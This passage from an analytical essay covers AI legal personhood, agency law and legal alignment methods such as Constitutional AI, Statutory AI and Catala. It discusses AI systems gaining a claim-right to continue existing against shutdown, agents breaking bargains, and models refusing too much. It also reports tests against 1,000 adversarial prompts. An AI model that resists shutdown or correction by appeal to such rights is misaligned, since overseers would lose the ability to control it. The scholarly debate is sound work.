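The best case for personhood concerns agents with no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that raises money, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. It compares this system to a ship, which authorities can arrest and a claimant can sue. But Alexander and colleagues point out that a case "against" a ship lets a court decide who gets the ship, even if the owner is absent or unknown, without making the ship a legal person. A court could perhaps seize an ownerless agent's account in the same way and pay Priya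 from it. She would then have a remedy even though the agent had no duty.

| Who has the duty | Whom Priya can sue | What her waiver does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop or the developer | Whichever of them owed her the duty | Releases that company only | Damages, or cancelling the sale |
| The agent, as if it were human | The shop or the developer, under existing law | Changes what the agent should do | The same legal remedies, and the developer can correct the agent |
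| The agent, as a legal actor without rights | The companies responsible for it | Lawmakers would have to decide whether releasing the agent also releases them | Damages or fines from those companies, or a ban on using the agent |
| The agent, as a juridical person | The agent | Releases the agent | Whatever the agent owns, and any human guarantee |

In the United States, lawmakers have mostly moved against AI personhood. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that prohibit it, although Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run alone. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

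### When can an AI agent bind its principal?

An agent may be able to change the shop's legal position even if it has no duties of its own. Suppose the shop tells its agent never to sell a bicycle for less than $900, and the agent accepts Priya's offer of $700. Whether the shop must deliver the bicycle depends on whether the agent had the power to make the sale.

Under agency law, this depends on a human seller's authority. Actual authority comes from what the shop has told the seller, and apparent authority from what the shop has led Priya to reasonably believe. If the shop presents the seller as someone who can set prices, a secret limit doesn't protect the shop. The seller has the power to sell for $700 but not the liberty, like the owner of Whiteacre who sold her field despite her promise. The shop has to deliver and can then claim its loss from the seller. If the seller is an AI agent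 without assets, the shop can't recover anything from it and bears the loss unless its contract with the developer covers it.

Since AI systems are not legal persons, these rules apply to them only by analogy. An encoder who wants to follow current law should give the power to the shop and add a constitutive norm that the agent's acceptance counts as the shop's. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets automated systems form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The scope of the norm is harder to encode. A policy engine that stores the $900 limit can block the sale, but if the sale goes through anyway, the limit alone doesn't determine whether the shop is bound, because that also depends on what the shop led Priya to believe.

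Agency law also has rules for unclear instructions. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines a user asking ChatGPT for a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The user may want to see the race, or may prefer a cheaper room in nearby Indianapolis. An agent sometimes has a duty to ask its principal in such a case. The agent's duty of loyalty would also forbid it to choose a worse hotel because the developer earns a higher commission there. Kolt and colleagues add that agency law limits when an agent may pass its work to a sub-agent, which matters if the assistant hands the booking to another company's software.

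Lawmakers can also take powers away. *Law-Following AI* suggests that Congress could make any official act by an AI agent void unless prior tests had shown that the agent follows the law. In Hohfeld's terms, an untested agent would have a disability. In government, this could work better than imposing a duty. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, but a void order has no legal effect even if nobody can sue over it.

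### Claim-rights and immunities for AI systems

Some writers would give AI systems claim-rights of their own. One proposal discussed at the workshop is to let them own property and make contracts securely. An AI system whose goals differ from ours would then have something to gain from trading with people and less reason to fight them. Supporters can offer this as a fallback in case nobody manages to build agents that reliably follow the law. But the proposal assumes that such a system would keep its bargains even when it could do better by breaking them.

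Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider natural personhood for some future AI systems, but they do not propose it for today's language models or recommend building systems that would qualify. A state can dissolve a company but cannot lawfully end a human being's personhood, so in Hohfeld's terms, humans have an immunity that companies lack. A future AI system with natural personhood would also have this immunity, and probably a claim-right to continue existing.

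Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that switching a system off need not destroy it, because it can resume later if someone stores its weights and current state. They compare this kind of shutdown to quarantine or pre-trial detention, which US law allows for public safety with procedural protections. They conclude that the law could require an off-switch with regular safety reviews, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

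This is a good answer to the claim that any right to exist would rule out an off-switch. It is less reassuring about how the switch would work in practice, since a court could end a suspension too soon. Alexander and Simon also suggest that systems with rights might cooperate more readily when people want to switch them off, but nobody can test that until such systems exist.

Hoel and Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have one. They also expect that granting AI almost any rights would lead to further rights and eventually disempower humans. They recommend that natural persons stay in control of AI systems and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. Their argument about consciousness doesn't rule out a company-like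 status, since companies have legal personhood without being conscious. Their argument about control applies to that status too, but depends on a political prediction that is hard to check.

They also raise a problem for anyone who has to write the rights down, because an AI system may not be a single entity. The shop's agent may run as hundreds of copies, and the copy that handles Priya's complaint may not be the one that sold her the bicycle. Whoever writes the rights down would have to decide whether a right belongs to one copy, to all the copies, or to the underlying model. Waiver would also be a problem, because a developer could train a system to give up a claim whenever the developer asked. A right against that developer would then offer little protection unless somebody else, such as a guardian, had to approve the waiver.

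## Should AI systems be aligned with formal rules or with law in plain language?

An AI agent's developer has to choose a form for its rules, regardless of who is legally responsible for the agent. The developer of the bicycle shop's agent could put it behind a program that enforces a formal duty not to mislead customers, or give it the text of the consumer law and let it work out what to do. Most work in "legal alignment", the field of designing AI systems to follow the law, takes the second approach.

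Kolt and colleagues distinguish three ways of using law for this purpose:

- Law can supply the content of the rules. The agent tells Priya the battery's real age because misleading her would be unlawful for a human seller.
- Legal interpretation can supply a method. Suppose a system's instructions say only "respect privacy", and a user asks it to find out who runs an anonymous social media account. It could compare the request with earlier cases and consider what the instruction is for.
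- Legal institutions can serve as a model. For example, people could have rights to information and control over an AI system like those that shareholders have over a company.

Earlier attempts to computerise law relied on translating it into formal rules, whereas language models can use statutes and judgments as written. Most of Kolt and colleagues' suggestions concern text, such as legal training data, written instructions and tools for searching case law. But they also include programming languages for law among the technical options, and a developer who follows their scheme could choose formal guarantees over a high probability of compliance.

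They also call legal alignment a "lower bound". Law covers only part of what matters to people, so a system could obey every statute and still be bad for its users.

### The case for plain language

The most obvious advantage of law in plain language is that a model can read it without anyone first encoding it as formal rules. Boeglin compares law to both a coach and an umpire, because statutes and judgments contain worked solutions that a model can learn from as well as penalties for bad conduct. When a legislature amends a statute, the developer can replace the old text with the new, but will also need to update any tests based on the old law.

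Text can also preserve the reason for a rule. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law, even when a passenger urgently needs a hospital. Lawmakers wrote many rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time, so perfect obedience can produce results that nobody wanted. A program that contains only the speed limit cannot recognise such a case. A model given the statute and court judgments about emergencies might recognise it, though it might also infer exceptions that don't exist.

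Law in plain language also has the advantage that courts already interpret it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) compares language models to judges. Judges extend the pattern of earlier decisions to new cases, much as models extend patterns in their training data. In both cases, more than one answer sometimes fits the pattern, and the choice between them then has to rest on something else.

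Caputo discusses two answers from legal theory. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should turn to the moral principles that best justify the existing law. Cass Sunstein emphasised analogies with particular cases, since people can often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory behind it. Caputo thinks each approach needs the other. The word "vehicle" gets much of its meaning from cases where people have applied it, but a past case is useful only if we know which of its facts mattered. He therefore suggests that AI systems draft rules together with examples, and that people respond to both.

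He also argues that rules in natural language can never fully specify what to do, and calls the hope that they could "the dead dream of legal formalism". Formal rules have the same problem, because wherever the meaning of the legal text is unsettled, whoever encodes the rules has to choose an answer or leave the term open.

The comparison with judges has weaknesses, though. A judge usually publishes reasons, and a higher court can correct her, whereas a model may interpret a rule differently from one conversation to the next without anyone noticing. The texts differ too, since courts interpret statutes, not the documents that AI companies write for their own models.

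### What companies write for their models

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its document a constitution. In its original "Constitutional AI" method, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites the answer. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and Anthropic uses these judgments for further training.

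According to Kolt and colleagues, Claude's original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It gave little guidance on which principles should prevail when they conflicted. The revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates such texts and is meant to give better guidance on conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, requires compliance with applicable law and ranks instructions in a "chain of command".

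In Hohfeld's terms, a chain of command is mainly about powers, because it determines whose instructions can override whose. This helps when a company's policy conflicts with a user's request, but it helps less when Alice and the colleague who wants to cancel her booking are at the same level. The assistant then needs to know who it made the promise to, and a ranking of instructions doesn't contain that information.

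The older constitution also mentioned rights without specifying who owed what to whom. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned the constitution's principles into 56 rules. One of them requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The duty is only to recognise the right in a response, although the wording looks like a claim-right. It's also hard to tell whether a response on an unrelated subject, such as a recipe, complies with the rule.

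### Five readers of the same rule

He and colleagues had five open-weight language models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations followed each of the 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the equality rule, this happened in over 85%.

These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, since one dissenter was enough for a case to count. If each of five judges independently gave the less common answer one time in ten, they would disagree in 41% of cases. To reach 85%, each would have to give the less common answer about a third of the time, which is still a lot. Some of this disagreement probably came from conversations to which the rule was irrelevant, like the pancake recipe, because the method has no separate step for deciding whether a rule applies.

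The researchers then tried telling the judges how to read the rules. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice. One keeps closely to a rule's words, another follows its purpose, and the other ten come from more specific maxims that courts use. They tested the strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations.

They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges who gave each answer. With yes-or-no answers and base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For all five rules, average entropy was highest or close to highest when the judges had no interpretive strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring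 humanity's benefit.

Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot. Suppose 11 of the 12 strategies lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", which gives an entropy of 0.41. If the developer permits only the "no" strategy and one "yes" strategy, the split becomes even and the entropy rises to 1. A developer therefore has to test which strategies help, as the researchers did.

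Another method changes the rule instead of the strategies. A model rewords the rule to reduce disagreement between interpreters, much as a government agency might clarify a vague statute. This made judgments more consistent too.

The experiment is good evidence that models can interpret the same text differently, and that instructions on interpretation can reduce the difference. It doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, because five judges can agree on a bad reading. The judges were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might follow the instructions more closely.

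### Giving a model the penal code

Most of the 56 rules are much vaguer than a criminal statute. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether articles of the French Penal Code could replace a company's constitution. The models received the articles as ordinary text in English translation.

The method has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts a user's prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person.
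2. The model under test answers the prompt.
3. The model receives the articles for that theme and has to explain whether its answer could lead to a violation, "even minimally".
4. The model rewrites its answer.

For confidential information, the model receives a single article, which sets a penalty of a year in prison and a €15,000 fine for disclosing secrets learned through a job or a temporary assignment.

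The test used 1,000 adversarial prompts, which people or programs write to get around a model's safety training. Delage and colleagues compared their method with the criticism and revision steps of Constitutional AI, which they ran four times for each prompt. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was harmful:

| Model | Harmful at first | After the constitutional method | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
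| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long as the constitutional method, about 44 seconds per prompt for Gemini compared with 101. When Gemini served as a second judge, it rated more of its own answers harmful than GPT-5 had, with 9.4% still harmful after Statutory AI and 19.2% after the constitutional method. Statutory AI left fewer harmful answers than the constitutional method for all three models, according to both judges.

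This is good evidence that one well-targeted revision can remove most harmful answers of these kinds, but weaker evidence that the law made the difference. The sorting step selected material to match the kind of harm in the prompt, while the constitutional method didn't match its principles to the prompt. The rewriting instruction also required the model to remove anything that could encourage "harmful, unethical, or illegal actions", even in fiction, which goes well beyond the penal code. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the names of the themes would have worked as well as the articles, although they report early signs that the articles helped, especially with weaker models.

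The test has other limits:

- The researchers picked the articles by hand.
- They left out prompts that fitted none of the five themes, such as some about assisted killing or false historical events. These made up roughly a fifth of the original data.
- They compared their method with only part of Constitutional AI, without the training that normally follows.
- All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

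It's also unclear how useful the rewritten answers were. The judges' score for each method was supposed to reflect usefulness as well as safety, but in every row of the results it is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so it adds no information. The researchers didn't test harmless prompts either, so a method that made the model refuse too much could have scored just as well.

For rights, the larger gap is that these articles are bans backed by punishment. The article on secrets, as translated, doesn't mention the person whose secret it is. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would identify that person's claim-right, or account for a patient's permission for her doctor to talk to her sister.

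### The case for formal rules

A program always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas the five judges gave different answers for the same conversation. A program can also mark where the rules give no answer. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit laws, does this by treating each rule as a default with exceptions. Heydari and Leowald propose extending it with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and more precise date arithmetic.

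Suppose an office has the following rule. If the assistant has promised someone a room, it keeps the booking, unless that person cancels, in which case it drops the booking, or the building manager needs the room for an emergency, in which case it moves the booking. For Alice's room, a program with Catala's defaults would return:

| Facts | Result |
|---|---|
| The assistant promised Alice the room, and no exception applies | Keep the booking |
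| Alice cancels | Drop the booking |
| The manager needs the room | Move the booking |
| Alice cancels and the manager needs the room | Conflict error |
| The assistant promised nothing, and no exception applies | Empty result |

The last two results, a conflict and an empty result, may be the most useful. A language model would probably give an answer in both cases, possibly a sensible one. The program stops instead, so a person can decide what should happen and add it to the rules. Heydari and Leowald treat a conflict as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and an empty result as a sign that it has a gap, but either could also come from a mistake in encoding the statute.

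Formal rules make auditing easier too. Heydari and Leowald's design records each step of a calculation with the legal provision behind it and the value it produced. A language model then turns this record into an explanation. A mistake in the explanation doesn't change the result, which the program has already calculated from the encoded rules. Writing rules formally can also expose faults in existing software, as when Catala helped people find a bug in the program that calculates French family benefits.

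Some properties can be proved for every possible case. To prove that a tax rule never produces a negative bill, the program uses a solver to search for facts that would make a bill negative. If the solver proves that no such facts exist, the property always holds. A designer could use the same method to check that nobody except Alice and the building manager can change her booking. This would protect an immunity that most languages for norms leave implicit. Testing a language model on sample conversations could not provide the same assurance, however many were tested.

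### Using verified law to train a model

Heydari and Leowald also want to use the checking program to train the model that writes the code. The model would get full marks for code that is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial marks for code that is well formed but fails, and no marks for code that is not well formed. It would write several versions of the code for each law, and training would favour the versions that scored above the group's average.

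For example, suppose partial marks are worth 0.5 and four versions score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Dividing each version's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model would become more likely to write code like the first version and less likely to write code like the last. If all four versions passed, the model would learn nothing from them, so the method discards such groups.

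Heydari and Leowald have so far presented only a design. They work through examples on German deadlines, the US Congress's power over interstate commerce, and international sanctions, but report no trained model and no comparison with other legal AI. They note that similar training has worked well in mathematics, where a program checks each step of a proof.

Formal checking provides less assurance in law than in mathematics. A proof checker starts with a formal statement of what the model has to prove, whereas in law the task is to write that statement. The checker can detect that the code is malformed or contradicts a test, but it can't compare the code with what the statute means. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that if the code contains the wrong rule, the checker "will faithfully verify a wrong conclusion".

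Their own summary of German deadlines contains an example. It puts the end of a period on the day before the date matching the trigger, which is correct for periods in which the first day counts. But if an event starts the period, the day of the event doesn't count, and a one-month period ends on the date matching the event. A letter that arrives on 10 March 2026 therefore starts a one-month period that ends on 10 April. Code that followed the summary literally would give 9 April.

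Both dates pass the two general checks that Heydari and Leowald describe, which require that the deadline not fall before the trigger or before the unadjusted deadline. An agent with the wrong code would always reject an objection that arrived on the last permitted day.

Heydari and Leowald suggest several safeguards. Worked examples from legal commentaries would catch this mistake if they included an ordinary period that starts with an event. Lawyers could also compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph. Another program could generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs, but somebody would still need to know the correct answers. If the tests miss a mistake during training, the model receives full reward for the faulty code and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake when it encodes other laws.

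The reward also trains a model to translate law rather than obey it. A model could become very good at encoding a duty to notify a security officer and still fail to notify the officer.

### Protecting only negative rights

Encoding a whole legal system would be a huge task, and countries disagree about much of its content. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a shorter list of negative rights that could apply internationally. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference. In Hohfeld's terms, they are claim-rights that others not do something. The proposal leaves out positive rights, such as the right to education, because the matching duties naturally fall on governments.

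An international agreement would list the protected rights, and a system of courts or similar bodies would decide disputed cases. An act would comply with the rights if and only if those bodies would judge that it did. AI systems would learn to predict these judgments and discard any plan that they expected to infringe someone's rights. People would rarely have to take a case to court.

This avoids requiring a complete account of human values and covers new kinds of harm without a new rule for each. Bajgar and Horenovsky present it as only part of what a safe system needs, because it specifies what the system must not do and leaves its goals to others. They also assume that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions.

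Applying even a short list of negative rights requires information about powers. Operating on a patient usually infringes the patient's rights unless the surgeon has consent. A system can't predict how a court would rule unless it knows who consented and whether that person had the legal power to do so.

A harder case is Thomson's example of a dying child who needs a drug in a box on your porch. Breaking open the box interferes with your property, but the child's claim to rescue is a positive one, which the list of negative rights leaves out. A system that discarded every plan involving damage to property would let the child die. The courts might decide that the emergency justifies the damage, and the system should then learn to expect that decision. But the courts would be weighing your property against the child's need, so the list would not have settled the case.

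The proposal would also do little for Alice if the assistant broke its promise to book her a room, because failing to help someone is different from interfering with them.

### When the law is unjust or has no answer

Law has sometimes supported slavery, racial discrimination and genocide. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned AI system must not comply with such laws. They find other cases less clear, such as a tax law that is valid but mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

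If AI systems could choose which laws to follow, people could no longer rely on the law applying equally to everyone, and the choice would partly depend on which company had trained the system. But a system that always obeyed the law would also be dangerous, since some progress has come from people who openly broke unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as a possible standard for judging when domestic law has gone too far. That seems better than relying on each model's moral judgment, although governments that pass oppressive laws are often the ones that dispute what human rights require.

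The form of the rules affects how an AI system handles unjust laws, but doesn't solve the problem. A program that enforces an unjust law will do so more consistently than officials did. A model that reads the law as text may refuse to enforce it, but may also misjudge a just law and refuse to enforce that. A designer could let the model decline to act and refer the matter to a person, without letting it take illegal action on its own initiative. This would work for an order to harm someone, but less well where declining is itself illegal, as with a duty to hand over records.

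Law can also fail to cover something that matters. Lawmakers wrote most existing rules for people, and some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when millions of fast AI agents do. In such cases, a set of formal rules can return an empty result and a text-based system can reason by analogy, but the law has no answer for either to find. Developers then need guidance from elsewhere, such as constitutions they write for their systems, so they still have to choose some values themselves. AI systems may also help draft future laws, in which case they would partly shape the rules meant to restrain them.

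### Letting a model interpret and a program check

Designers can combine formal rules with plain-language law by having a language model interpret the language and a program enforce whatever can be stated exactly. In Heydari and Leowald's example about Congress and interstate commerce, the legal test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The model has to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason. The program then checks that all five have an answer, in the right order, and that the conclusion follows, but it can't determine whether an activity such as growing marijuana at home is economic.

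Several of the designs divide the work along these lines:

| Design | What needs interpretation | What the program does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and Leowald, deadlines | A model writes the law as code | Checks the code and calculates the date | The code contains the wrong rule |
| Heydari and Leowald, commerce | A model judges each factor | Checks that the argument is complete and valid | The model misjudges a factor |
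| Bajgar and Horenovsky | A trained system predicts the court's judgment | Discards plans that it expects to infringe rights | The prediction is wrong |
| AgenticRei, the run-time policy engine | Someone defines how tool calls match the rules | Blocks actions that no rule permits | The action gets the wrong description |

For an office assistant, the design with factors looks most promising because it keeps judgments about language separate from the rule. Before anyone cancels a booking, the program could require answers to a few questions: who the assistant promised the room to, who is asking to cancel, and whether the first person has authorised the second to do so. A model would answer these from the chat, quoting the message it relied on, and the program would then apply the rule to decide whether the request is valid.

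Suppose Alice writes, "Sam can look after my bookings while I'm away", and Sam then asks the assistant to cancel one. The model has to decide whether "look after" includes cancelling. If the model decides it doesn't, the program will refuse Sam's request, but the record will contain Alice's sentence and the model's reading of it. Alice could then correct that one answer without anyone having to rewrite the rule.
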